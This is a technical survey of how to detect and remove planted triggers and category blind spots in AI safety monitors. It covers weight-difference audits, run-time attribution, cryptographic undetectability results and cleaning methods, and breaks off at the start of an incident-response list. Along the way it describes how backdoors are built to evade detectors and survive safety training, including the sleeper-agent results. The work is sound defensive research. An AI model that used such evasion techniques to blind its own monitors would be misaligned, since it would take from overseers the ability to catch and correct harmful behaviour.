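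A developer who finds a string that blinds the monitor will still want to know whether it is a planted trigger or a general weakness. *ToxScreen* describes a test that partly distinguishes the two for refusals and sentiment. It measures how closely the model's response to its input depends on the parameters behind the normal behaviour, first with the string and then without it, and divides the first result by the second. Planted triggers tended to lower this ratio to 0.8 or less, while most other effective strings did not. A similar test for a monitor would need an internal measure of how harmful the monitor judges an input to be.

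### Catching a trigger in use

An attacker who uses a trigger has to show it to the monitor. Run-time detection exploits this by checking, for each input, whether the monitor reached its answer in the normal way. The developer doesn't need to know the trigger in advance.

Keenan and colleagues' method, functional attribution, asks how well a set of trusted examples can explain the model's answer to a new input. It makes many slightly altered copies of the model by nudging its weights, then records how each copy's error changes on the trusted examples and on the new input. For the new input, the model's original answer counts as correct. Two inputs that depend on the same internal machinery should get better and worse together as the weights change. A triggered input depends on different machinery, so its errors should follow a different pattern. The score is

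the average, over trusted examples z, of the correlation between error(z) and error(new input),

and a low score is suspicious.

Functional attribution told triggered inputs from ordinary ones with a ROC-AUC of at least 0.98 in all eight tests on language models with 2 billion to 8 billion parameters. One model misbehaved only when a user's biography implied a certain occupation, a trigger that no list of strings would capture. Functional attribution scored 0.98 on this model, while the best of four detectors that inspect activations scored 0.76. On another model, which the researchers had trained to look normal to such detectors, functional attribution scored 1.00 and the best activation detector scored 0.91.

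The method also worked on image classifiers, which, like monitors, choose a single label. It averaged 0.93 on the scale from 0.5 to 1 described above, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence and 0.77 for Neural Cleanse. When only 0.1% of the training images were poisoned, its average fell to 0.63. Part of that drop may be because some backdoors hardly worked, and a defence can't score well by stopping an attack that was already failing.

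The main obstacle to using functional attribution on live traffic is the amount of compute it needs. Most activation-based detectors run the model once per input, while functional attribution runs it many times and also calculates gradients. Keenan and colleagues suggest first using a detector that needs less compute to pick out suspicious inputs.

False alarms are just as serious a problem. One option they mention is a threshold at which the detector flags 5% of trusted inputs. In a service with a million exchanges a day, it would flag about 50,000 of them, compared with 500 for the monitor in the earlier example. A developer could more realistically run the detector on a random sample of exchanges that the monitor passed, or on accounts already under investigation.

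The trusted examples must be ones the monitor handles normally, which a correct verdict alone doesn't guarantee. A few bad examples would not ruin performance, which fell only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted set contained the trigger.

### Comparing the monitor with a matched model

The search methods so far look for a string, but some triggers are subjects or situations. Haselhorst and colleagues' method, activation-matched fine-tuning, looks for whole regions of input on which a suspect model behaves differently from a clean one. It works as follows:

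1. Take a public model believed to be clean, which need not be the suspect's own base model.
2. Fine-tune it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts to reproduce the suspect's activations at every layer. The result is a reference model.
3. Run both models on a larger and more varied set of prompts.
4. For each prompt, add up the distances between the two models' activations across the layers, and read the prompts with the largest totals.

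The reference model learns to imitate the suspect model from ordinary prompts, which almost never trigger the hidden behaviour, so it copies everything about the suspect except that behaviour. The two models then agree on most prompts and disagree where the suspect does something that was absent from the reference's training data.

The researchers used the same 518 groups of ten prompts for every suspect. For eight backdoored chat models, the groups containing the trigger scored between 5 and 67 standard deviations above an ordinary group. The researchers also scored how useful each ranking would be to an auditor, with 1 meaning that the most relevant groups fill the top ten places in the right order. The rankings for the eight models scored between 0.30 and 0.80, while random rankings averaged about 0.02 or less.

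Prompts that nearly matched the trigger stood out much less. For the four backdoors that the researchers trained themselves, near-miss groups scored between 0.7 and 3 standard deviations above an ordinary group, and a score of 0.7 would hardly stand out among 518 groups. The researchers had also specified a few trigger-related groups by hand, reasoning that any large set of prompts would contain something similar. That assumption is more plausible for a popular subject than for a secret phrase, so the method looks better suited to finding category blind spots than random strings.

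To work on a monitor, this method would need to start the reference model from a trusted copy of the monitor. Otherwise, a reference model trained only on ordinary prompts would never learn how the monitor handles harmful ones, and every harmful category would stand out, whether or not the monitor had a blind spot there. A trusted copy should avoid most of this problem because it can already recognise harm. The developer should also keep the matching prompts ordinary. If they included the blind category, the reference model could learn the blind spot too, and the difference that the method relies on would disappear.

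## Comparing a monitor's weights with a trusted copy

Activation-matched fine-tuning can find a fault only if some of the auditor's prompts activate it. A developer who has a trusted copy of the monitor can also compare the two models' weights directly, and much of that comparison needs no prompts.

Comparison is easiest when nobody was supposed to change the monitor. Its weights should equal those of the stored copy, so the developer subtracts one set from the other, and any nonzero difference is a fault, whatever its effect on the monitor's behaviour. This reveals even tiny edits. The agents that Dabholkar and colleagues used changed as little as 0.0003% of a model's weights, which would be 12,000 numbers in a model with four billion parameters, and the subtraction would list every one. Legitimate changes can also produce differences, for instance when an engineer converts the monitor to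 a lower numerical precision to save memory. The developer can then convert the stored copy in the same way and compare again. Proving that the stored copy is itself unchanged requires a separate check.

Honest retraining changes nearly every weight, so a difference from the trusted copy is weak evidence of tampering by itself. The developer needs to check whether the declared change explains the whole difference. To measure the normal difference, the developer can retrain the trusted copy several times with the declared settings and checked data.

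*SilentCall* reports that, at both model sizes tested, the poisoned model's weights had moved further from the base model's than those of a model trained by the same recipe without the poison. The gap remained when both had trained for the same number of steps. But poisoned examples made up half of the training data, and a few dozen among 33,000 would move the weights far less.

Without a matching recipe, the size of the change in weights barely helps to identify tampering. *Cleave* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured 44 public models, 23 of which had been edited to stop them refusing harmful requests. In 16 of the 23, the edit changed the weights by less than 5% of their original size, while an honest fine-tune for programming changed them by 127%. Ranking the models by size of change gave a ROC-AUC of 0.57, barely better than guessing.

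### WeightWatch

The structure of the change is more informative. Suppose a layer has three inputs and three outputs, and fine-tuning changes its nine weights by these amounts:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Output 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Output 3 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

All nine numbers changed, but every row is a multiple of (1, 2, 2), so the table contains only one pattern. An input of (1, 2, 2) shifts the layer's output by (1.8, 0.9, −1.8), while an input of (2, −1, 0) doesn't shift it at all. A change like this can strongly affect one kind of input and have no effect on others, which is what a targeted blind spot requires.

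Singular value decomposition, or SVD, finds such patterns in a matrix of any size. It writes the difference ΔW between the new weights and the old ones as a sum,

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

in order of strength. Each v is a direction in the layer's input that the change responds to, each u is the direction it adds to the output, and σ is its strength. In the example, v₁ is (1, 2, 2)/3, u₁ is (2, 1, −2)/3, σ₁ is 0.9 and the other strengths are zero. A matrix with few patterns is called low-rank. Real differences also contain many small changes, so researchers measure how much the first pattern dominates by dividing σ₁² by the sum of all the σ². If the other two strengths in the example were 0.1 instead of zero, the first pattern's share would be 98%.

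*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) proposes that the strongest directions correspond to behaviours the model acquired in fine-tuning. Its method, WeightWatch, takes the top 20 output directions from each of two matrices in every layer. It then runs the fine-tuned model on ordinary traffic and records the lowest and highest similarity between each direction and the model's activations. If a later input produces a similarity outside the recorded range for any direction, WeightWatch flags the input and widens the range to include the new value.

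The false alarm rate falls as the method processes more traffic. After n ordinary inputs, the chance that the newest one sets a record high in a given direction is 1/n, as is the chance of a record low. With t directions, the rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. The method tracks 1,280 directions in a 32-layer model, so guaranteeing a rate below 1% would take 256,000 inputs. The actual rate is lower than this bound because one unusual input often breaks several records at once.

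Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine kinds of backdoored chat model, each of which answered harmful requests when a trigger was present. The results depended on how the backdoor was inserted. LoRA, in the first row, is a common fine-tuning method that restricts the change in weights to a low-rank one.

| Training method | Triggered inputs flagged before the model replied | Flagged by the end of the reply | False alarms on ordinary traffic |
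|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA (five triggers) | 27–100% | 67–100% | 0.2–0.4% |
| Full fine-tuning (three triggers) | 38–82% | 56–99% | about 1% |
| Poisoned reinforcement learning (one trigger) | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.7% |

The headline figures of 56% to 100% come from the third column. A monitor that answers in one word produces almost no reply to examine, so the second column is probably the better guide. The lowest figure in that column is 27%, because the trigger consisted of ordinary words that also occurred in the traffic used to set the ranges. WeightWatch did much better when the researchers repeated the run with different trigger words.

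That explanation suggests that category blind spots would be harder to detect, since ordinary traffic may well include the category. The closest experiment used three models that other researchers had trained to forget a subject. WeightWatch flagged 91% of exchanges about Harry Potter in one model and 95% of those about harmful content in another, but only 36% of those about hazardous biology and hacking in the third. Zhong and Raghunathan had first removed the forgotten subject from the ordinary traffic, which a developer can't do without knowing the subject.

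The developer can still read the inputs that set the records. When Zhong and Raghunathan did this without removing anything, many of the record-setting conversations with the first model were about Harry Potter. They also tried it on popular public models. In OLMo, unexpectedly many records came from requests to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney, which they traced to a dataset used in the model's fine-tuning. For a monitor, the developer would compare the subjects of the record-setting inputs with the declared change. If the change was supposed to add examples of a new kind of fraud but most of these inputs are about one company, someone should find out why.

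Neither use has been tested on a safety classifier. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that an attacker who knows the method can evade it.

### Telling tampering from honest fine-tuning

A strong single pattern doesn't prove tampering, because LoRA produces low-rank changes by design. Hurtado (2026) ran into this problem in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, an audit of public models. Of these models, 57 no longer refused harmful requests and 37 had only harmless modifications. The first pattern's share of the change separated the two groups with a ROC-AUC of 0.90, but it can't distinguish an edit that removes refusals from one that strengthens them.

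Hurtado therefore also measured the distance between the model's activations for harmful and harmless prompts, divided by the same distance in the trusted copy. Combining the two measurements raised the ROC-AUC to 0.95. With a threshold set on other model families, the audit caught 90% of the tampered models and wrongly flagged 11% of the untampered ones. The second measurement would suit a monitor well, since a monitor's sole purpose is to separate harmful from harmless content, and a developer could calculate it for one category at a time.

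The choice of trusted copy matters more than the choice of statistic. Hurtado's audit still caught a tampered model when it used the wrong clean relative for comparison. It failed when the trusted copy had been tampered with in the same way, because subtracting one model's weights from the other's largely removes a fault they share. A monitor's developer should therefore choose the trusted copy from its own archive and never accept one supplied with the suspect model.

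Huang and colleagues used the 44 public models to test a more specific audit, based on what they call spectral coupling. Each layer of a language model has two kinds of matrix that write into its shared internal state, one belonging to attention and one to the feed-forward part. The audit examines the leading output direction u of the change in each, and measures:

- **Coupling.** This is |u_attention · u_feed-forward|, which is near 1 if both matrices changed along the same direction. Edits that suppress one behaviour tend to do this.
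- **Subtraction.** This is −cos(uᵀΔW, uᵀW₀), or zero if that is negative, where W₀ is the trusted copy's matrix. It is 1 when the change cancels weights that were already there. Honest fine-tuning adds something mostly unrelated to the old weights, so the value stays near 0.

In the three-by-three example, uᵀΔW is (0.3, 0.6, 0.6). If the old weights along u were (−0.6, −1.2, −1.2), the change halves them and the subtraction score is 1. If the old weights were instead (0.8, −0.4, 0), the score is 0, even though the change is the same. No method that uses only ΔW could tell these cases apart.

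The audit combines these scores with the strength of the leading pattern and takes the median over five middle layers. It runs in under 15 seconds on an ordinary processor. All 21 honest models scored at most 0.0292. Of the 23 tampered models, 22 scored at least 0.88, and the other scored 0.0915, close to the honest ones. The groups don't overlap, but with only 21 honest models, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 13% at the 95% confidence level.

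A model's representations of different kinds of harm are partly separate, so tampering can weaken its safeguards on one subject and leave the others mostly intact. The audit doesn't depend on which subjects anyone tests, and all four models with damage limited in this way scored above 0.99.

The audit detects direct weight edits that cancel something. Poisoned fine-tuning adds to the weights in much the same way as honest fine-tuning, so I don't expect a backdoor planted through training data to score highly. A low score is therefore evidence only against direct edits of this kind.

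### Learning from models with known faults

Poisoned training may be easier to recognise by comparing a model with known examples. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to label whole models as clean or backdoored. They started with a collection of labelled models, subtracted the common base model from each, and rescaled the results. They then selected the 1,000 individual weights that best separated the two groups and trained a logistic regression on them, which multiplies each weight's value by a positive or negative coefficient and sums the results.

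On TrojAI's models, this simple method worked well in five of six rounds, with a ROC-AUC between 0.89 and 1.00. Its ROC-AUC fell to 0.52 in the remaining round, where the test models had different triggers from the labelled models and also differed in other ways.

The method generally needs about 50 labelled models of the same design. A company with one monitor would have to make them, planting triggers it chose in half of them. Fifty fine-tuning runs may be affordable for a small classifier, but a real attacker's trigger could differ from all of the company's. The sixth round suggests, though not conclusively, that this could be a problem. In a separate test on small image classifiers, a version of the method trained on one type of trigger recognised the other type with a ROC-AUC of at least 0.83.

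Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, managed with far fewer examples. They fine-tuned copies of a general model on harmful requests with compliant answers, on harmful requests with refusals, and on harmless tasks. Averaging the weight changes gives one typical harmful change, μ_C, and one typical non-harmful change, μ_N. They then find the mixture γ_C μ_C + γ_N μ_N closest to the change in an unknown model, allowing no negative amounts, and score it as

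γ_C / (γ_C + γ_N).

If the best mixture has γ_C = 0.2 and γ_N = 0.6, the score is 0.25.

Across 760 models, the score correlated almost perfectly with the share of harmful examples in the training data. The most relevant test compared pairs of models trained on the same prompts in the same order, with only the answers to harmful prompts changed. This resembles poisoning a monitor by changing its labels. The score separated the pairs with a ROC-AUC of 0.99, compared with 0.74 for the size of the change and 0.57 for a classifier score based on WeightWatch's decomposition. Using four to eight reference models of each kind worked nearly as well as using 16.

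A developer could adapt this by training reference monitors with the labels deliberately flipped in one category. Four references for each of 200 categories would require 800 fine-tuning runs, so in practice the developer would cover only the categories most likely to attract an attacker. A low share of bad data is also a concern. Bao and colleagues trained each mixed model on 100 examples, so a single harmful example made up 1% of the data, and scores were already less consistent at the lowest shares. In the example of 32 bad labels among 33,000, the share is about 0.1%.

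### Reading the trigger from the weights

Trying candidate triggers one at a time works only if the list includes the right one. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, showed that the weight difference, ΔW, can sometimes reveal the trigger. A model that has learned to react to a token must have changed how its early layers process that token. So for each token in the vocabulary, the method takes the trusted base model's representation at each early layer, multiplies it by ΔW, and measures the length of the result.

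The raw lengths are nearly useless, because every fine-tune of the same base model affects some tokens more than others. Rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore trained about five clean models for comparison and gave each token k the score

z(k) = (length for k − average length in clean comparisons) / standard deviation in clean comparisons.

The method reports the token with the highest score at any of the layers it reads. In one comparison, it found the trigger in all three models with this adjustment and in none without it.

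Khilar fixed the rules in advance, then tested the method on new backdoors in two small language models. In all 14 cases, the top-ranked token out of roughly 50,000 belonged to the trigger phrase. The 14 models shared six trigger phrases, so the evidence is slightly weaker than 14 independent cases would provide, but chance can't explain the result.

Khilar then built backdoors to evade the method. The method found the trigger in 0 of 16 models with one design. A second design also evaded it every time, without making the backdoor any less effective. With that second design, the trigger still ranked first at one or more individual layers, so reporting the top candidate from each layer would have included it. Nobody has measured how many false leads that would add on clean models.

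The method's output suits a monitor because the developer can run the look-up test on a single candidate token. The monitor's one-word answers aren't a problem either, since the method examines only how the model takes in its input. The bigger doubts are about scale, because none of the models had more than half a billion parameters and one training prompt in eight contained the trigger. Khilar cites a different weight-based detector whose ROC-AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

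### Inspection by an AI agent

A developer can also ask an AI agent to check the weights for tampering. Dabholkar and colleagues gave an agent read-only access to vision-language models, which take both images and text. The agent could not run the models and had no clean copy, sample inputs or triggered images. It flagged every backdoored model and none of the clean ones. The signs it reported included a few layers with abnormally large weights compared with the layers around them, and weights that pushed directly towards a particular verdict.

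The paper gives no count, but its experiments produced seven backdoored models from five clean ones. Even with seven detections out of seven, the true detection rate could still be only 65%, and with no false alarms on five clean models, the false alarm rate could still be 45%. The seven models are also not very independent, since agents made all the edits under the same instructions. The result shows that an agent can spot this style of edit, but it gives little evidence about detecting poisoned training, which spreads small changes over many weights.

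The evidence on this is discouraging. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, a working note from the Alan Turing Institute, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to identify the bad model in a pair by reading the weights as text, without running any code.

| Fault in one model of the pair | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Poison mixed in throughout training | 10 of 10 |
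| Poison added by later fine-tuning | 7 of 10 |
| Adapter trained to lie or run scams | 23 of 32 |
| Adapter with a hidden trigger | 13 of 32 and 17 of 32 |

An adapter is the small set of extra weights that LoRA trains. Guessing would get at least seven out of ten right about 17% of the time, and at least 23 out of 32 about 1% of the time. The two results for hidden triggers, from runs with different amounts of reasoning, are what guessing would produce. The model did not identify the trigger or describe what the fault did in any run. Its perfect score came on a model trained separately from its clean partner, so those two models differed far more than a monitor and its previous version would.

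The tasks were also easier than a real audit because the agent knew that one model of each pair was bad, but harder because it had no programming tools. With those tools and a trusted copy, an agent could calculate the decompositions and scores described above and investigate anything that looked odd. As with any other detector, the company would first need to test the agent on its own monitors, including some poisoned at realistic doses.

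## What no scan can rule out, and cleaning a monitor without finding the fault

Better agents and scanners will find more faults, but they may not find all of them. Cryptographers have proved that no test that runs in a practical amount of time can detect certain backdoors, provided that some well-studied mathematical problems are as hard as they seem. Developers therefore also need ways to make a monitor safe without first finding its faults.

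### Undetectability as a game

The proofs treat detection as a game. A referee tosses a coin and gives an examiner either a clean model or an altered one, and the examiner has to say which it is. The examiner's advantage is

|share of altered models flagged − share of clean models flagged|,

so guessing scores 0 and perfect detection scores 1. An examiner who flags 70% of altered models and 20% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.5.

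The examiner knows the attacker's general method but not the secret choices, such as the trigger. The examiner may use any procedure whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. Without that limit, the examiner could try every possible secret. A backdoor is undetectable if every such examiner's advantage shrinks towards zero as the models get larger.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that an attacker can backdoor a classifier, whatever procedure trained it, in a way that testing won't reveal. No efficient examiner who can only send the model inputs and read its answers will find even one input on which the altered and original versions differ. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. Digital signatures depend on the same assumption.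 A company that rents a monitor and sees only its verdicts is in this examiner's position, so no amount of testing can clear the monitor.

An examiner who sees the weights still can't find an input that triggers the backdoor, but might notice something odd in the network. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that backdoors can be hidden from such an examiner, but only for simple networks with one hidden layer of randomly drawn weights. Detecting the backdoor would require solving lattice problems of the kind used in post-quantum encryption for one type of network, and a statistical problem called Sparse PCA for another. The results hold even if the examiner also has the training data. However, anyone who sees a single triggered input can learn to trigger the fault on any other input, so one logged incident could expose the backdoor.

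*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends the result for visible weights to neural networks in general, but only if the supplier scrambles every model before release with a technique called indistinguishability obfuscation. That technique is still impractical, and a developer can refuse a scrambled model. The version for language models also assumes a reliable way to hide messages in ordinary text.

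### The 2026 result for image classifiers

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to networks that people use. Its theorem covers pre-trained image classifiers, and its only hardness assumption is about Sparse PCA.

Suppose somebody has t lists of d random numbers. Either the lists are pure noise, or a few positions, the same ones in every list, tend to vary together. In symbols, the task is to tell

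N(0, I) from N(0, I + θvvᵀ),

where v is a hidden direction with only k nonzero entries and θ is the strength of the pattern. Researchers believe that no efficient method works when k is at most about √d and θ is small enough. With d = 10,000 and k = 100, there are more than 10²⁴⁰ sets of positions to consider.

This is a conjecture, like most cryptographic assumptions, but the resulting guarantee is weaker than most in cryptography. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say how fast the examiner's advantage shrinks, and that known algorithms for Sparse PCA are faster than brute force.

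They also tried three existing detectors on nine combinations of network and image collection, with ten backdoored and ten clean models in each. The mean advantage was 0.12 overall, 0.14 for Neural Cleanse, 0.01 for FeatureRE and 0.21 for UNICORN. Because the advantage is an absolute difference, even a useless detector would score above zero on samples this small. By my calculation, a detector that flagged models at random about as often as Neural Cleanse did would average roughly 0.16. Neural Cleanse flagged slightly more clean models than backdoored ones. UNICORN may have done better than chance, since it flagged 31% of the backdoored models and 17% of the clean ones.

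Simply measuring accuracy would have done better on some of these models. On one dataset, the backdoored ResNet-18 networks averaged 78.3% accuracy, while their clean counterparts averaged 86.8%. Accuracy varied little between copies, so an examiner who knew what to expect could have caught most of the backdoored ones. The test would have been far less useful on vision transformers, where the gap was between 0.2 and 1.4 percentage points. These results don't contradict the theorem, which applies as layers grow ever wider and guarantees nothing about a network of a particular size.

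### How far the theorems reach a text monitor

The query-only theorem carries over most easily, because it holds however the model was trained. The 2026 theorem is harder to apply because it covers networks that end in a stack of fully connected layers, a design closer to a multi-layer probe than to a fine-tuned language model. Choudhary and colleagues also leave open whether an attacker could find working triggers for text.

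Their definition of a clean model matters even more to a developer. Pre-trained networks have no natural range of clean versions to compare with, so the researchers created one by adding weak random noise to the original weights. The noisy networks gave the same answer as the originals on at least 97% of test images. The theorem shows that an efficient examiner can't tell the noisy networks from backdoored ones. They argue that a sound detector must accept the noisy networks as clean because they behave like the originals.

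A developer with a trusted copy of the monitor can compare the weights and reject both versions without knowing which has the backdoor, because no honest process adds that noise to a finished monitor. Somebody who downloads a model from a stranger has no trusted copy to compare it with. Comparison is less useful after honest retraining, which also changes the weights and can partly hide an attacker's changes.

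The theorems also describe what the best possible attacker could do, and most attackers will be less careful. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that poisoned training data probably won't produce an undetectable backdoor, given how well spectral methods detect such poisoning. Detectors can still fail against ordinary attacks. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2025) reports that they do well on standard benchmarks but much worse when the attacker trains the backdoor more or less intensively than usual. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a 2026 benchmark study, found that some techniques could flag poisoned models but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself.

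Finally, the theorems assume that the attacker controls an important part of training. In the random-weight networks, the attacker used the prescribed algorithm and data and controlled only the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore suggest that the customer supply the random numbers, or that several servers generate them together so that only one server needs to be honest. A company that trains its own monitor can similarly have a second team choose the random seed after the first team has fixed the data and code.

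#### When the examiner also sees the trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) model run-time detection as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. The defender receives a model and one input, and must say whether that input triggers a backdoor. The attacker's method has to work for a randomly chosen trigger, because defence would be impossible if the attacker could choose the trigger freely.

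Let ε be the share of ordinary inputs on which the backdoored model differs from the original. With unlimited computing time, the defender can win almost every time if and only if ε is far smaller than 1/VC. Here VC is the VC dimension of the class of models, the largest number of inputs to which the class can give every possible combination of labels. For neural networks, it is at least roughly the number of parameters, so for a monitor with four billion parameters, ε would have to be well below one in four billion. A blind spot for a whole category would affect a far larger share of inputs.

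Limited computing time makes defence even harder. Christiano and colleagues proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence works for every program of reasonable size. They also found a fast defence for small decision trees when inputs are uniformly random. Run-time detection can therefore work for some kinds of model, but there is no general guarantee that it will work for a large neural network.

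### Repairing answers without finding the fault

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) introduce a method that removes backdoors without detecting them. They compare it to washing, which removes germs that nobody has seen, and credit the comparison to the cryptographer Or Zamir. Their simplest example is a program that adds numbers modulo n, keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by n.

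Suppose n is 100 and the program wrongly gives 0 for 27 + 58. Instead of asking for that sum directly, the user picks a random number u and asks three other questions:

1. What is 27 + u?
2. What is 58 − u?
3. What is the sum of those two answers?

If u is 40, the answers are 67, 18 and 85. If u is 91, they are 18, 67 and 85 again. The random number always cancels out, and the user never asks the program the question it gets wrong.

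The program may answer other questions wrongly too. If it fails on a random 15% of its inputs, all three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³). The user can repeat the process with new random numbers and take the majority answer. When n is large, 101 repetitions reduce the chance of a wrong result to about 1%, and 301 reduce it to roughly 1 in 40,000.

The example works because the faults are scattered at random. An attacker could instead corrupt every pair of numbers that adds up to 85. These are only 1% of all pairs, but the third question is always about one of them, so the repaired program would fail every time. A category blind spot is similarly concentrated, and defending against deliberate faults requires choosing the questions more carefully.

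Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues found such choices for three kinds of learning task:

- **Fourier-heavy functions.** These include yes-or-no rules that depend on only a few of the inputs, and shallow decision trees. The method produces an entire clean model.
- **Linear functions.** The correct answer is close to a weighted sum of the inputs. The method repairs one answer at a time.
- **Polynomial functions.** These also allow products and powers of the inputs. Again, the method repairs individual answers.

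In each case, the repaired answers are essentially the same whichever model the attacker supplied, as long as the model is accurate on average, which the defender can check with a few random examples. The main security assumption is that the task's correct answers are close to a function of the right kind. The theorems also require a known distribution of inputs, such as one that makes every point in a region equally likely.

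A text monitor meets neither condition. We know of no rule for working out whether one message is harmful from verdicts on several random messages, as there is for sums, and nobody can write down the distribution of real conversations. A linear probe seems a better fit because its score is a weighted sum, but its activations are not uniformly distributed and the basic method greatly magnifies errors. To repair an answer to within a tolerance δ, the method needs a model that is usually accurate to within δ/20n, where n is the number of inputs. With 4,096 activations, the probe would have to be about 82,000 times as accurate as the answer it helps to produce, so training a new probe would be easier.

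### Practical ways to clean a monitor

Developers have four more practical options, none of which requires knowing the trigger.

| Method | Effect on a hidden trigger | Effect on a category blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase each input | Breaks some triggers that depend on exact wording | Little, because the subject stays the same |
| Fine-tune on trusted data | Removes some, suppresses others | Good if the data covers the category |
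| Prune, then fine-tune | Removes some that survive either step alone | Depends on the data |
| Rebuild from trusted data | Removes any fault that came from the old fine-tuning data or later edits | The same |

#### Rephrasing inputs

Rephrasing means having another model reword each input before the monitor judges it. *Probe before You Talk* (2025) describes a version that translates text into German and back, assuming this will keep the meaning but remove the trigger. But *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) explains that a trigger can be a writing style, a sentence structure, or even the way a particular model paraphrases text.

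*Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. After paraphrasing, a backdoor still worked 95% of the time, but the model gave valid answers to only 66% of ordinary questions. A monitor may tolerate rewording better because it has to recognise harm, not answer the question.

The monitor is safest when it judges both the original and the reworded input, and flags the input if either version looks harmful. If each version has a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the combined rate can't exceed 0.2%. An input that passes in its original wording but not when reworded also deserves a closer look, because something in the original wording may have changed the verdict.

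#### Fine-tuning on trusted data

Evidence on fine-tuning is mixed, even for a single attack. Choudhary and colleagues fine-tuned the final layers of their backdoored image classifiers on a few hundred clean images. The table shows how often the trigger worked before fine-tuning and after 20 passes through the data.

| Images | Small convolutional network | ResNet-18 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
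| Everyday objects | 99.5% → over 99% | 93.5% → 40.3% | 99.6% → over 99% |
| House numbers | 75.5% → 71.1% | 80.4% → 3.1% | 95.5% → 63.6% |
| Road signs | 75.0% → 4.9% | 60.8% → 21.9% | 70.8% → 56.2% |

Accuracy on clean images recovered much sooner. The small network's accuracy on everyday objects rose from 74.1% to 79.1% after one pass, close to the original 80.2%, but the trigger still worked. A developer who watched only accuracy would have thought the repair had succeeded.

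*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper from Anthropic, found that backdoors in language models can survive standard safety training. It also found that adversarial training, which provokes bad behaviour and then penalises it, can teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely. Retraining a monitor on newly discovered jailbreaks is similar, so a developer shouldn't count on it to remove a hidden trigger.

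*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports an attempt to replicate that work with Llama models. The researchers trained five models to repeat a hostile sentence when a trigger appeared, then fine-tuned them on either ordinary helpful answers or answers in the style of a pirate. Some models had learned from answers that another model wrote after reasoning in a scratchpad that the researchers then deleted. Adam and SOAP are algorithms for adjusting weights during training.

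| Backdoored model | Ordinary answers | Pirate answers |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, scratchpad, Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
| 70 billion, no scratchpad, Adam | Not removed | Removed |
| 70 billion, scratchpad, SOAP | Not removed | Removed |
| 8 billion, scratchpad, Adam | Not removed | Mostly removed |
| 8 billion, no scratchpad, Adam | Not removed | Not removed |

"Removed" overstates the result, because the backdoor came back when the researchers trained the pirate-style models to talk normally again. In some other runs, it disappeared early in fine-tuning and returned as the same training continued, so a single test in between would have missed it. The successful treatments also used unusually high learning rates and reduced the models' general ability.

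These backdoors came from at least 100,000 training examples, half of which contained the trigger. A monitor's backdoor might come from only a few dozen, which could make it easier to remove, because backdoors in the replication were generally more persistent after more backdoor training. However, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can rewrite any neural network so that it gives the same answers but ordinary gradient descent, the basic method of fine-tuning, doesn't change it. A developer should therefore at least check that fine-tuning has changed the weights.

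#### Pruning

Pruning deletes neurons that behave unusually or stay inactive on clean data, in the hope that the backdoor depends on them. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) cites earlier work in which pruning or fine-tuning alone could fail against sophisticated attacks, but combining the two weakened or removed some of those backdoors.

Pruning a monitor carries an extra risk because the neurons that recognise a rare weapon may also be inactive on ordinary traffic, and removing them could create a new blind spot. The clean data therefore has to include harmful examples from every category, and the developer should repeat the category tests after pruning.

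A developer can test any of these treatments by planting a known, harmless trigger in a copy of the monitor, applying the treatment, and checking whether the trigger still works. The developer should check again after some further training, in case the trigger returns. If the trigger stays gone, that is evidence only that the treatment works on similar triggers.

#### Rebuilding

Rebuilding means fine-tuning a new monitor from a trusted base model on checked data. None of the suspect monitor's weights go into the new one, so the developer doesn't have to erase the blind spot. A fault in the base model, the policy or the checked data can still carry over, so a developer who suspects the base model should choose one from another supplier.

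Cleaning makes most sense when retraining is too expensive. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues require a repair method to cost less than training a new model, since otherwise the defender could just retrain. A company can't easily repeat the pretraining of a large general model, but it can afford to fine-tune a small classifier on about 33,000 examples. I would therefore rebuild most monitors and use cleaning only as a stopgap.

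### What to do once a monitor is under suspicion

An unexplained run of misses in one category, or a weight difference that no declared change explains, is enough reason to start the following steps. Nobody who could have altered the monitor, and no AI agent that worked on its training, should take part in them.

**1. The developer can replace the monitor** with a trusted copy or one from another builder. A trusted copy may be older and miss recent jailbreaks, so the suspect monitor can keep running beside the replacement. Its flags are still useful, because a blind spot causes misses rather than false alarms, but its approval alone should no longer let anything through.

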